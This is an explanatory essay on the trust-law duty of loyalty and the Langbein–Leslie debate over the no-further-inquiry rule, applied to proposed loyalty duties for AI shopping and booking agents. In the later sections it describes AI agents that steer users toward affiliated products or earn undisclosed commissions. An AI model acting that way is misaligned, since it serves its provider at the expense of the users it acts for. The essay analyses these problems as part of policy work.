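# Sole Interest or Best Interest: The Trust-Law Loyalty Debate and AI Agents

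## The trustee's duty of loyalty and the no-further-inquiry rule

In trust law, the duty of loyalty requires a trustee, who manages property for other people (the beneficiaries), to act in their interest and not for personal gain. American courts have traditionally enforced this duty strictly. Under the no-further-inquiry rule, if the trustee had a personal stake in a transaction that nobody authorized, the beneficiaries can cancel it, however fair it was. The Yale law professor John Langbein (2005) argued in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* that courts should instead uphold the transaction if the trustee proves that it was prudent and in the beneficiaries' best interest. The same disagreement now bears on AI agents, software that carries out tasks such as comparing offers and buying things, because the companies behind them may earn money from the choices the agents make for users.

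A trust separates owning property from benefiting from it. Suppose Ruth, who has two small children, owns a rental house. Her will leaves the house to her friend Daniel and requires him to collect the rent, look after the building, spend the income on the children, and give them the house when the younger one turns 25. Ruth is the settlor, the person who sets up the trust. Daniel, who holds title to the house and can sign leases, is the trustee. The children, who are entitled to the benefit of the house, are the beneficiaries. Daniel is also a fiduciary, someone the law requires to act for another person's benefit.

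Boxx (2002) recounts in *Of Punctilios and Paybacks* that early trustees were fairly passive holders of title with few powers. After shares in the South Sea Company sank in 1720, British lawmakers confined trustees to investments on an approved list. When trusts later came to hold more financial assets than land, trustees got wide discretion to manage those assets, and the law checked their use of it through two duties.

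The duty of prudence concerns how well the trustee does the work. Section 804 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute that states can enact, requires reasonable care, skill and caution. If Daniel lets the insurance lapse and the house burns down, the children can sue him for imprudence, and he can try to show that a careful person would have done the same. The duty of loyalty concerns whose interest the trustee serves. Daniel breaks it if he moves into the house, even if he pays the full market rent on time and is an excellent tenant.

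The usual statement of the duty of loyalty comes from § 170(1) of the Restatement (Second) of Trusts (1959), an influential summary of American case law. That section requires a trustee "to administer the trust solely in the interest of the beneficiary". The Uniform Trust Code, which Langbein helped draft, barely changes this wording in § 802(a): "A trustee shall administer the trust solely in the interests of the beneficiaries." Arizona's *Duty of loyalty* statute repeats that sentence word for word.

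The key word is "solely", which gives the sole-interest rule its name. The rule forbids not just theft but any unauthorized conflicted transaction, meaning one that the trustee makes for the beneficiaries while also having a personal interest in it. Boxx's examples are buying or leasing trust property, selling one's own property to the trust, selling trust property to a company one largely owns, and taking an opportunity that belonged to the trust. The trustee may still receive reasonable pay for the job.

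### What happens in court

Suppose Daniel buys the house. An appraiser values it at $300,000, and Daniel pays the trust that amount. Two years later the house is worth $360,000, and the children sue through a guardian.

Under the traditional rule, as Loring and Rounds (2026) describe it in *A Trustee's Handbook*, the children need to show only that Daniel engaged in self-dealing and that the trust's terms did not authorize it. A federal appeals court explained in *Fulton National Bank v. Tate* (1966) that a beneficiary need not prove that the fiduciary gave in to temptation, acted in bad faith or gained anything, or that the beneficiary suffered any harm.

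Daniel will want to produce the appraisal and testify that he advertised the house for months and nobody else offered as much. This won't help him, because the court conclusively presumes that his own interest tainted the sale, and no evidence can rebut that presumption. Under this no-further-inquiry rule, once the children have shown an unauthorized conflicted transaction, the court does not ask whether it was fair. The children's complaint is that Daniel stood on both sides of the sale, which he did, so good faith and a fair price are no defense. Courts and commentators argue that this severity removes temptation and deters other trustees, and that it is justified because a trustee who controls the records can easily conceal a bad deal. Langbein disputes all three arguments.

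The sale is voidable, meaning it stands unless a beneficiary chooses to undo it. Daniel has no such choice, so the children can gain from a rise in the house's value without bearing the loss from a fall. They want the house back now that it is worth $360,000, but they would have kept Daniel's $300,000 if the value had dropped to $240,000. Under the Uniform Trust Code, however, a beneficiary has only one year to sue after receiving a report that adequately discloses the possible claim and the deadline. Without such a report, the limit is five years from the day the trustee leaves office, the trust ends or the beneficiary's interest in it ends, whichever comes first.

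If the children win, the court can order rescission, which reverses the sale. Daniel gives back the house and the trust gives back his money. If he has already resold the house for $360,000 to an innocent buyer, the court can instead order disgorgement, which makes him hand over his $60,000 gain even though the trust got full value when it sold. Damages apply when the trust is worse off, say because the trustee underpaid. The Uniform Trust Code makes the trustee liable for the larger of two amounts, the sum that would put the trust where it would have been without the breach or the trustee's profit from the breach. Courts have sometimes gone beyond ordinary compensation. In the 1977 case over the estate of the painter Mark Rothko, as Langbein notes, New York's highest court awarded "appreciation damages" against executors who had sold paintings in conflicted transactions, to deter others.

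A trustee can owe the trust money without breaching any duty. Suppose Daniel hires a roofer at the going rate of $20,000, the roofer does sound work, and the roofer later sends him $1,000 as a thank-you. Daniel must pay the trust the $1,000, because § 1003(a) of the Uniform Trust Code makes a trustee accountable for any profit arising from the administration of the trust, "even absent a breach of trust". The drafters give a commission or bonus from a third party as an example of such a profit.

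Cases are harder when the trustee's interest is less direct, as in *Tate*. Steve Tate was the executor of an estate that leased land to the Georgia Marble Company, and he had long wanted to swap a piece of his own land for one of the company's. The company eventually agreed but refused to close until the estate had renewed its leases, and the parties signed both deals on the same day. The court put the burden on Tate to prove that he had made no profit on the swap. If he failed, he had to hand over the profit, and Boxx explains that it made no difference whether the estate had got worse lease terms as a result.

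The Uniform Trust Code sorts transactions that may involve a conflict of interest by how close the trustee is to the other party. When trustees deal with the trust on their own account, courts conclusively presume that a conflict affected the transaction. When they deal with a spouse, a close relative, their own lawyer or a company in which they have a significant interest, they can rebut that presumption by proving that the conflict did not affect the transaction, and a fair price helps to prove this. In all other cases, the beneficiary must prove both that a conflict existed and that it affected the transaction.

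That sort of proof requires documents, which the trustee usually has. In *Matter of Potter Exemption Trust* (2025), a trustee had leased trust land to a business that employed the trustee, and the beneficiaries asked for the business's tax returns and accounts. The trial court ruled for the trustee without a trial. Montana's Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that beneficiaries cannot be required to prove a breach before they may see the information they need to prevent one. Loring and Rounds contrast this with the strict rule, since a beneficiary who can invoke that rule does not need to see the other party's books.

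### *In re Will of Gleeson*

The best-known hard case for the rule comes from Illinois. Mary Gleeson owned 160 acres of farmland, which she leased to the partnership of Con Colbrook and William Curtin for a year at a time, starting each March 1. She died on February 14, 1952, without having signed a lease for the coming year, and her will made Colbrook trustee of the land for her three children.

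Colbrook was now on both sides of the lease. He let the partnership stay for one more year and was open about it, discussing it with two of the children. He raised the cash rent from $6 to $10 an acre, which gave the trust $640 more on 160 acres. The next year he found another tenant. When he filed his accounts, the children objected that he had kept his share of the farming profits.

Colbrook argued that good tenants are hard to find at two weeks' notice, that he had already sown part of the land with wheat, that he had been honest, and that the trust had lost nothing. The trial judge overruled the children's objection. In 1955 the appellate court reversed, without finding that Colbrook had lied or underpaid. It held that good faith and the absence of loss were no justification, and it ordered him, in Langbein's summary, to give up the profits from his crop. The season was long over and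 there was no lease left to rescind, so disgorgement was the entire remedy. The trust ended up with more than it would have received from an unconnected tenant on the same terms, because it kept the rent and also collected Colbrook's profit.

The judges thought that when Gleeson died, Colbrook could have stayed on as tenant and declined the trusteeship, or become trustee and given up the lease. They also pointed out that he had not shown that he tried to find anyone else to farm the land. Langbein reads the case to mean that a trustee must let the land lie unused rather than rent it to himself, but nobody established in court that the land would have lain unused.

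Illinois has since put the rule into a statute. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Duty of loyalty* section, in force since January 2020, a beneficiary can void a conflicted transaction, and the trustee must then disgorge any profit from it. The section also lists exceptions.

### Three ways out

The main exceptions are forms of permission, which can come from the settlor, from the beneficiaries or from a court.

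The settlor can write permission into the trust. Ruth's will could have said that Daniel may buy the house at its appraised value. Courts also infer permission when a settlor knowingly picks a trustee who has a conflict, such as a relative who is also a beneficiary. This did not help Colbrook, although he was Gleeson's tenant when she died and she had chosen him as trustee. But a settlor cannot excuse a trustee from acting in good faith. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a clause that shields the trustee from liability is also invalid if the trustee drafted it, unless the trustee proves that it is fair and that the settlor was adequately told about it.

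The beneficiaries can consent before or after the transaction, but their consent counts only if they knew their rights and the material facts, and if the trustee did not obtain it by improper conduct. Silence is not enough, according to the comment to § 1009 of the Uniform Trust Code, and when trustees deal with the trust for themselves, the terms must also be fair and reasonable. One beneficiary's consent does not bind the others. Colbrook could hardly have met these conditions with a few conversations, especially since the third Gleeson child was legally incompetent and someone else would have had to consent for him.

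Finally, the trustee can ask a court to approve the transaction in advance. The trustee describes the plan, the beneficiaries get notice and a chance to object, and the judge decides whether the transaction is in their best interest. Langbein stresses that the court therefore does inquire into the merits, provided that the trustee asks beforehand. He concedes that the drawbacks are publicity, delay and expense. Two weeks before the start of a farm year, delay alone might have ruled out such a proceeding.

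### Human agents and AI agents

Most people who act for others are not trustees. When a homeowner hires a broker to sell a house, the homeowner is the principal and the broker is the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so.

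The sole-interest rule also applies to agents, but Langbein observes that it causes less trouble there because an agent who wants to go ahead with a conflicted transaction can ask the principal. Daniel cannot ask Ruth. Some statutes have also loosened the rule for agents. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law on documents that authorize one person to handle another's affairs, an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest is not liable just because the agent also benefits. Loring and Rounds, who defend the strict rule for trustees, quote that provision with evident regret.

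Computer scientists use "agent" in another sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites the textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a computer agent is a program that operates autonomously, perceives its environment, adapts to change and pursues goals. The definition does not include a principal, consent or loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) found that computer scientists have done little work on loyalty, although it is central to agency law.

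Calling software an "AI agent" does not by itself create a legal agency, because software is not a person in law and cannot agree to act for anyone. A company could agree to act as its users' agent, but selling a product called an "AI agent" is not such an agreement. Any duty of loyalty would have to rest on people or companies behind the software. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from August 2026, would place it on the developers that build AI agents and the deployers that offer them to consumers.

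## Langbein's case for a best-interest rule and the replies to it

Langbein would keep the presumption against a trustee like Daniel but let him try to overturn it. His replacement for the sole-interest rule has two parts:

1. A trustee must run the trust in the beneficiaries' best interest.
2. If the trustee has not acted in their interest alone, the court presumes a breach of that duty. The trustee can rebut the presumption by proving that the transaction was prudent and served the beneficiaries' best interest.

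The children would still need to show only that Daniel stood on both sides of the sale. The burden of proof would then shift to him, and he would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. Langbein would not require "clear and convincing" evidence, the higher standard that courts apply to correcting a mistake in a will, because a trustee can usually testify, whereas the person who made the will is dead.

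The test is objective, so Daniel's sincere belief that the sale was good for the children would not be enough. The court would ask whether a prudent trustee in his position would have thought so. It would judge him on what he could have known at the time, so the later rise in the house's value to $360,000 would not count against him. But the $300,000 appraisal would not be a sufficient defense, because Ruth's will required him to give the children the house, and he would have to explain why he sold it at all. Unless the trust badly needed cash, he would probably lose under Langbein's rule too.

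Langbein also worries that giving trustees a defense could discourage beneficiaries from suing, because a trustee normally pays the beneficiary's legal costs only if the trustee loses. He proposes making the trustee pay the beneficiary's reasonable costs whenever the trustee could prudently have sought advance approval without endangering the deal. This has to include trustees who win, since those who lose normally pay already.

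Melanie Leslie, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, answered him the same year with *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule*, in the William & Mary Law Review (2005). She makes related arguments in *Trusting Trustees* (2005) and *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves* (2010).

### Conflicts that help the beneficiary

Langbein's first premise is that some conflicts of interest are good for beneficiaries. Suppose a trust has to sell a Monet at Sotheby's to pay taxes, and the trustee would pay more than any other bidder. The trustee's bid would bring the trust more money, but a beneficiary could later undo the purchase or claim the profit on a resale. A sensible trustee therefore doesn't bid, and the painting sells for less. Comment b to § 78 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, as Leslie quotes it, makes the trustee's purchase a breach "even as the highest bidder at a public auction".

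The traditional defense, from Austin Scott's treatise on trusts, is that a trustee who wants to buy has a reason to discourage other bidders. Langbein finds this argument absurd for a sale at Sotheby's, where no museum will ignore a Monet because the trustee speaks ill of it. He takes the danger more seriously at a rural land auction, where an executor who wants the farm has little reason to seek competing bids. In both cases he would let the fiduciary prove that the sale was properly run.

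Leslie's account of the strict rule suggests a better defense than Scott's. She calls it a prohibition with a procedural safe harbor, because a trustee who discloses everything and gets approval first may go ahead. In *Davoue v. Fanning*, the 1816 New York decision that brought the strict rule into American law, the court already said that a trustee could ask it for permission to bid. The trustee in the example has time to ask because the auction is annual, and a Monet is valuable enough to justify the legal fees. The rule therefore causes a loss in the example only if the trustee fails to ask.

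*In re Kilmer's Will* (1946) is harder to answer. The executors of an estate had to sell a property to pay taxes, and an investor named Cohen offered more than its appraised value. One executor, Ely, thought Woolworth might pay even more. The others agreed to turn Cohen down only if Ely promised to buy the property himself at Cohen's price if both buyers dropped out. Both did, and Ely had to buy. Years later, some beneficiaries had the sale undone. The judge accepted that the price was fair and everyone had acted honestly, but feared that upholding the sale would give less honest executors a "blueprint". Ely had given the estate a free guarantee and lost the property because of it. He could perhaps have gone to court before completing the purchase, if he had known he needed to.

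In *Boardman v. Phipps* (1967), a trust owned just over a quarter of the shares in a private company. Tom Boardman, a solicitor, and another agent of the trust planned to reorganize the company and sell some of its assets. They needed more shares to do this, which the trust declined to buy. The two agents bought them with their own money, using information they had acquired while representing the trust. All the shareholders gained from the plan, including the trust. The House of Lords nevertheless made the agents hand over the profit on their own shares, though it allowed Boardman generous pay for his work.

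Langbein calls this unjust enrichment of the trust, which would have been worse off if the agents had done nothing. He also points out that the fiduciaries in *Boardman*, *Kilmer* and *Gleeson* had all disclosed the material facts beforehand to fellow fiduciaries or beneficiaries. But disclosure without valid consent leaves the decision with the conflicted fiduciary. A defender of the judgment can add that an adviser who may buy the shares personally is badly placed to advise the trust whether to buy them. The agents' profit is easy to measure, but nobody can know what the trust would have done with a disinterested adviser.

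### Can courts find out the truth?

The second premise is historical. English judges settled the strict rule in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, in the Court of Chancery, which was very bad at establishing facts. Lawyers had to write out all their questions to a witness in advance, without knowing the answers, and could ask them only once. Nobody cross-examined witnesses in front of the judge. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor, who also sat in the Cabinet and presided over the House of Lords, was the court's only judge. Lord Eldon, who held that office, said in 1803 that in most such cases "no Court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth". Langbein calls the result "Bleak House law", after Dickens's novel about an endless Chancery suit.

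Courts now have live testimony, cross-examination and discovery, which lets each side demand the other's documents before trial. Trustees must keep clear accounts, and judges hold gaps in the records against them. In the 1950s beneficiaries usually had to ask for information, but the Uniform Trust Code requires trustees to volunteer the facts that beneficiaries need to protect themselves. Langbein also questions the old argument's logic. He thinks courts should not refuse to hear a trustee who has hidden nothing just because some trustees hide their wrongdoing.

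Leslie argues that the strict rule makes up for the weak position of beneficiaries, who have trouble monitoring the trustee, usually cannot leave, and get little help from market competition. Her case doesn't depend on poor court procedure, since better procedure helps only a beneficiary who suspects something and can afford to sue. Langbein expects reputation to restrain trustees to some extent, because the lawyers who draft trusts deal repeatedly with the same local trust companies. He reports that Leslie fears those lawyers would rather please the trust companies, which can send them business.

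Disclosure also has limits. *Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting Beneficiaries* (Boxx, 2006) observes that professional trustees often send statements too complex for an ordinary beneficiary to understand. Amateurs may lack the time or skill to report properly, and a trustee who resents a relative may deliberately say nothing. Langbein expects amateurs to be the main users of his defense, but concedes that their records have improved less than those of professionals. He answers that a trustee with poor records will find it hard to carry the burden of proof.

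Langbein's sharper reply is that beneficiaries have just as much trouble detecting carelessness, yet a trustee accused of imprudence may put on a full defense. He asks why disloyalty should be different. One possible answer is that carelessness is rarely planned, while a trustee who wants to buy trust property chooses when to do it and can write the record of the deal with a future lawsuit in mind.

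The disagreement depends heavily on how often judges would wrongly accept a trustee's defense, and neither Langbein nor Leslie offers a measurement. Suppose a trustee could make $60,000 from a deal that is bad for the trust, and there is a one-in-three chance that the beneficiaries find out and sue. Under the strict rule, the trustee then hands back the gain, which leaves an expected profit of $40,000, ignoring legal costs and damages. Even the strict rule therefore deters too little, as Langbein notes. If the trustee could offer a defense, and judges wrongly accepted it in one bad deal out of four, the chance of having to pay would fall from one in three to one in four, and the expected profit would rise to $45,000. If judges never made this mistake, the defense would not weaken deterrence at all, and honest trustees like Ely would keep what they had bought.

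### The exceptions and corporate law

Langbein's third premise is that the law has already abandoned much of the strict rule. English law traditionally made trustees work for free, because every fee comes out of the beneficiaries' money, but American law lets them charge a reasonable fee. Many states let a bank that serves as trustee deposit the trust's cash with itself, and nearly all let trustees invest in mutual funds run by their own corporate group, which earns fees from them. These trustees must still act in the beneficiaries' best interest, so one who sticks with an in-house fund that persistently does much worse than its competitors is in breach.

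Langbein wants to make the logic of these exceptions the general rule. He still called the existing standard "very harsh" in 2019 and described an enormous amount of conflicted activity in practice, according to Advisor Perspectives' *John Langbein Awarded the Frankel Fiduciary Prize* (2019).

Leslie calls the mutual-fund statutes part of a "troubling" trend. Langbein admits that the financial industry promoted and profited from them. But he doubts that lobbying fully explains them, since the industry has not escaped the higher standard of care for professionals or the spread of punitive damages.

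His inference has a weakness even if the statutes are good. A legislature that permits in-house funds considers a whole class of transactions in advance and can attach conditions, such as annual disclosure of fees. But Langbein's defense would let any trustee justify any kind of deal afterward. So someone could support the mutual-fund statutes and still deny Daniel a chance to justify buying the house.

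Langbein's most ambitious comparison is with corporate law, which began with the same strict rule for directors and gave it up. A director who wants to do business with the company must now disclose the conflict to the other directors, and those without a stake in the deal decide whether it is fair to the company. Some jurisdictions make a director who skips these steps prove fairness in court. Langbein thinks this has worked well, but he concedes that trusts are different. Most American trusts have a single trustee, so there may be no disinterested colleague to decide. Unlike shareholders in a public company, beneficiaries often cannot sell their interest, and they can usually remove a trustee only for cause.

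Leslie looks at what happened when lawmakers applied corporate standards to charities, which, like trusts, lack shareholders to watch over the managers. She cites a 2007 Urban Institute survey in which more than a fifth of nonprofits had done business with their own board members in the previous two years. Among those spending at least $10 million a year, the figure was 41 percent. Of the nonprofits that reported such deals, 74 percent had paid market value in at least some of them, and only 51 percent had ever paid less. The survey shows that conflicts are common under a lenient standard, but not how many of the deals hurt a charity or whether trustees would behave the same way.

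Leslie would require a charity's board to approve such deals in advance and to show that they beat the market, perhaps by 20 percent. Langbein's rule may be closer to this than it seems, because he says his defense would use the same standard as advance court approval. Under that standard, according to a passage of the Restatement (Second) that Leslie quotes, a court will ordinarily refuse to let a trustee buy trust property if someone else would pay the same price. A trustee who only matched the market might therefore lose under Langbein's rule too.

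### Moral norms and domination

Some replies don't depend on how well courts find facts. Leslie argues that loyalty works best when trustees regard it as a moral duty as well as a legal one. On her account, trusts depended on conscience before any court would enforce them, and the Chancellor later enforced an obligation trustees already had. She predicts that Langbein's test would "strike a fatal blow" to loyalty as a moral norm and increase opportunism "at least at the margins". This is plausible for a bank whose staff learn the rule in training, but less so for an amateur who has never heard of it. Leslie herself later treated amateurs differently.

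Criddle (2017), in *Liberty in Loyalty*, rejects the idea that the duty of loyalty exists mainly to deter harm. He draws on republican political theory, which holds that a person who is dominated is unfree even if no one interferes with them. On the Oxford Law Blogs (2017), he defines domination as "subjection to another party's arbitrary control". A servant with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could turn cruel at any time. On this view, a trustee who may profit from the trust without permission likewise holds a dangerous power over the beneficiaries, even if every deal so far has been fair. Criddle therefore opposes weakening either the ban on unauthorized conflicts or the duty to give up unauthorized profits.

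Alexander Boni-Saenz, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that reformers have to estimate how likely a trustee is to abuse a conflict and decide how much risk is acceptable, while Criddle needs to ask only whether the trustee has the capacity to interfere. In a fiduciary relationship, the trustee always has that capacity.

This argument has a problem, because even a trustee with no conflict has great power over the beneficiaries, and the law controls most of that power by reviewing the trustee's conduct afterward. Langbein could reply that his own rule does the same, since a trustee who must prove to a judge that a deal was prudent and in the beneficiaries' best interest does not have *arbitrary* control. Criddle's theory still explains something that Langbein's leaves out. Under the strict rule the children can reject Daniel's purchase simply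 because they never agreed to it, whereas under the best-interest rule they may have to accept a deal that he chose and a judge approved.

### Where the law went

American law adopted more than one answer. The Restatement (Third) kept the strict rule for trustees. The passage Leslie quotes from § 78, published two years after Langbein's article, still treats good faith, fair terms and the absence of profit as immaterial.

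The Uniform Trust Code had already adopted a compromise in 2000, when § 802(c) made the presumption rebuttable only for dealings with close relatives or affiliates. Langbein would make it rebuttable for all conflicts. His rule also differs from the wording of § 802(c), which implies that the trustee must show that the conflict did not affect the deal. Under his rule, a trustee with mixed motives could still win if the deal was prudent and best for the beneficiaries. Boxx reads the official comment as requiring proof of best interest, but warns that the commissioners who approve a uniform act do not vote on its comments.

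Boxx and Leslie disagree about how much § 802(c) weakened the strict rule. Banks and trust companies do most of their self-dealing through affiliates, so Leslie concludes that the section nearly ends the rule for professional trustees. Boxx agrees about the affiliates but thinks that cautious institutions will dislike a rebuttable presumption almost as much as an irrebuttable one. She adds that the older law was not always stricter. Beneficiaries first had to show that the trustee had a substantial personal interest in a deal with a related party, and if they failed, the court tested the deal only for prudence. Now they get the presumption without having to show that interest.

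Leslie moved partway toward Langbein's position on amateur trustees. In a later article, to which Boxx was replying, she proposed letting them defend a conflicted transaction by showing good faith. She reasoned that the strict rule cannot deter most amateurs because they do not know it. Her defense may be easier to establish than Langbein's, which also requires prudence.

The best-interest idea went furthest in the law of agency, where § 114(d) of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act protects careful agents who serve the principal well and also benefit themselves. The provision does not mention a presumption of disloyalty, which Langbein would keep for trustees. JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest* calls the provision a "direct hit" by people who want to weaken fiduciary duties.

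Many of these agents act under a durable power of attorney, which stays in force after the principal loses mental capacity. The agent is often a spouse or child who will inherit whatever the principal doesn't spend, so the conflict exists from the start. Other agents can ask the principal to permit a conflicted transaction, but a principal who has lost capacity cannot give permission and can monitor the agent no better than Ruth's young children can monitor Daniel. The drafters accepted the conflict because people want their families to look after them and the main alternative, a guardianship supervised by a court, is slow and expensive.

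## Which loyalty standard the AI proposals adopt

Recent proposals for loyal AI agents borrow the vocabulary of fiduciary law, but they differ on the same questions that divide Langbein and Leslie. Under some proposals, a conflict of interest is a wrong in itself. Under others, it is a wrong only if the user ends up worse off, and most proposals don't specify who bears the burden of proof. They also face a problem that didn't arise for Ruth's children, because her will named Daniel as trustee. Several companies may be involved in providing an AI agent, possibly without any of them having promised the user anything.

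### Who would owe the duty

Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, published its brief by Ella Genasci Smith, Victor Y. Wu and Jennifer King on August 25, 2026. They would place the duty on developers and deployers because nobody could enforce it against software, which is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment. But they doubt that courts will impose this duty on their own, because the common law of agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, so they want Congress or regulators to create it.

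Lange (2026) thinks in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the duty can arise without a statute. Trusteeship is fiduciary because it is a recognized legal category, but other relationships become fiduciary through how they develop. On this view, a company that designs an assistant to seem attentive and invite reliance has undertaken to act for the user, even if its terms of service deny it. The duties depend on control, so a company that sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and companies that share control share the duties. The HAI brief names both developers and deployers but does not explain how to divide responsibility between them.

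The two proposals also cover different products. Lange's covers systems that people use over long periods, such as companions, tutors and general assistants. Stanford HAI would impose the duty only when an agent acts for a user with delegated authority. A companion chatbot that never buys or books anything could therefore fall under Lange's proposal alone, while a single purchase by a shopping agent the user has never used before could fall under Stanford HAI's alone.

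The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, places the duties on the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to make the agent comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations by the agent counts as the provider's own. If a provider took such measures and its agent still made one disloyal purchase, there might be nobody to fine, although another clause seems to let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) remove the provider from its register.

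### What Stanford HAI asks for

Stanford HAI would require companies to act in their users' best interests within the delegated task, "free from undisclosed conflicts of interest". It breaks this down into four obligations:

1. Companies should disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
2. They must not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine" the users' interests.
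3. They should use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
4. They should get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas such as financial services.

In the trade press, *The Fiduciary Frame* (Nair, 2026) described this as a duty to act in the user's "sole interest". The brief does not use that phrase, and the second obligation does not fit it. The example for that obligation is a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. If the affiliated hotel were instead the cheapest and best-reviewed, and the company had disclosed its commission, none of the four obligations would forbid the booking or the commission. A trustee would have to hand over the commission, as Daniel had to hand over the roofer's $1,000.

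Stanford HAI does not think disclosure is enough, however. Users need the time and skill to understand a disclosure and another service to switch to, and they may never see the options an agent rejected. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, for example, buys products from other websites inside the Amazon app. According to the brief, users do not learn how it weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. Their protection therefore depends on the ban on harmful steering, which, like Langbein's test, requires examining the merits of what the agent chose.

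Whether a breach requires the user to be worse off depends on the obligation. Steering is a breach only if it materially undermines the user's interests. For data, the brief follows the rule for lawyers, who breach their duty by trading stocks on a client's information even if the client loses nothing. A company that gathered competitive intelligence from its users' purchases would be in breach even if every purchase was good for the user.

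The brief leaves a large gap by not addressing the burden of proof. Langbein's rule protects beneficiaries mainly because the court presumes disloyalty until the trustee proves otherwise. Without that presumption, a user would have to prove that the agent passed over something better, which Stanford HAI expects users not to see. The brief concludes that private lawsuits would achieve little, since breaches are hidden and each user loses only a small amount. It recommends reporting serious incidents to the FTC and giving agents verifiable identities, but these measures would not settle who bears the burden of proof. The brief also does not discuss disgorgement, the obvious remedy when a company profits and the user loses nothing.

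### The pension-law model

Stanford HAI takes the limited scope of its proposed duty from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on private-sector pension and benefit plans. ERISA makes people fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions, such as managing a plan's assets. An employer can be a fiduciary when it invests the pension fund but not when it decides to close a factory. Likewise, a company would owe loyalty for what its agent does on a user's behalf but not for the rest of its business. Stanford HAI would start with already regulated fields, such as health care and finance.

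The Stanford HAI brief borrows ERISA's scope but not its standard of loyalty. ERISA uses the trust-law formula, requiring fiduciaries to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries". If Congress copied both the scope and the loyalty standard, it would adopt stricter language than Stanford HAI requests.

Courts have not read "solely" to forbid every benefit to the fiduciary. In *Donovan v. Bierwirth* (1982), the company LTV was trying to take over Grumman, an aircraft maker. The trustees of Grumman's pension plan, who were also Grumman executives, refused to sell the plan's Grumman shares to LTV and had the plan buy more. The federal appeals court in New York explained that trustees may make a decision that incidentally benefits the company or themselves if they reasonably conclude, after a careful and impartial investigation, that it is best for the plan's members. But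 they must decide with "an eye single" to the members' interests. The court upheld an injunction against the Grumman trustees, whose investigation had fallen well short of that standard.

This is more lenient than the no-further-inquiry rule, under which an impartial investigation would not have saved Daniel's purchase. But it is stricter than it first appears, because the court closely examined how the trustees had reached their decision and would not have accepted a good result alone.

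In addition to the general duty, ERISA lists prohibited transactions and exemptions. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), current and former employees claimed that Cornell's retirement plans had overpaid two financial firms for recordkeeping. ERISA prohibits a plan from buying services from a firm that already serves it, but exempts reasonable arrangements for necessary services at a reasonable price. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the employees had to allege only the prohibited transaction. The exemption is a defense, so the fiduciary must raise and prove it.

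The result looks a lot like Langbein's proposal, since the law prohibits the transaction unless the fiduciary can justify it. But Congress decided in advance which kinds of transaction a fiduciary may defend. A law on AI agents could use the same structure by banning commissions, listing exceptions and making companies prove that they qualify for one. The justices recognized that their reading could let weak lawsuits go forward, and pointed to other ways for trial judges to screen them. Weak lawsuits would be a bigger problem for a company whose agent makes millions of purchases.

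### The AI AGENT Act

Warner's bill would let people send AI agents of their choice to online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Providers would have to register with the FTC. The U.S. Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows that Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051 and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The HAI brief still calls it a discussion draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described the bill as pending in the committee. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

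Descriptions of the June draft's loyalty standard vary. A one-page summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) refers to a "duty of loyalty", and the office's press release, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), refers to users' "best interests". Neither phrase appears in the draft. Davis Wright Tremaine writes of agents acting "solely in a user's best interest", which merges the sole-interest and best-interest rules that Langbein wanted to separate.

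The draft prohibits an agent from acting in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". This clause requires both a benefit and a detriment, so it does not cover a commission that leaves the user no worse off. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a guide to the draft, confirms that providers might earn money from affiliate links, as long as the agent has not put its own interests ahead of the consumer's.

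Another problem is that the clause refers to a benefit to the agent, which the draft defines as software, but the provider collects the commission. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads the draft as a ban on "double agents" that secretly work for a platform. Warner surely intends this, but a court might take the definition literally.

Two further prohibitions would cover some of what this clause misses. An agent may not cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, even if nobody profits, and it may not act against the user's directions or "reasonable expectations". The second prohibition applies even when there is no harm. Users could argue that they reasonably expected a shopping agent to ignore commissions, and a company could not defeat that argument with terms of service that conflict with the agent's duties.

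In some ways the draft is stricter than trust law. Ruth could have authorized Daniel to buy the house, but under the draft users could not waive the agent's duties by any form of consent. The draft also bans selling users' data or using it for advertising or profiling, whether or not anyone is worse off. Stanford HAI would allow these practices with informed consent.

However, the draft's rules on proof come close to reversing Langbein's presumption of disloyalty. A certificate from a recognized private body creates a rebuttable presumption that the agent complies with its duties. The certifying body cannot get most of its revenue from any single provider, but it could still depend on fees from the industry as a whole. The draft does not otherwise allocate the burden of proof, so the FTC would normally have to prove a violation. Goodman points out that this could be hard, because an honest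 mistake about what a user wants may look like favoritism toward the provider. The agent must keep records of its actions, but a list of purchases does not show why it made them.

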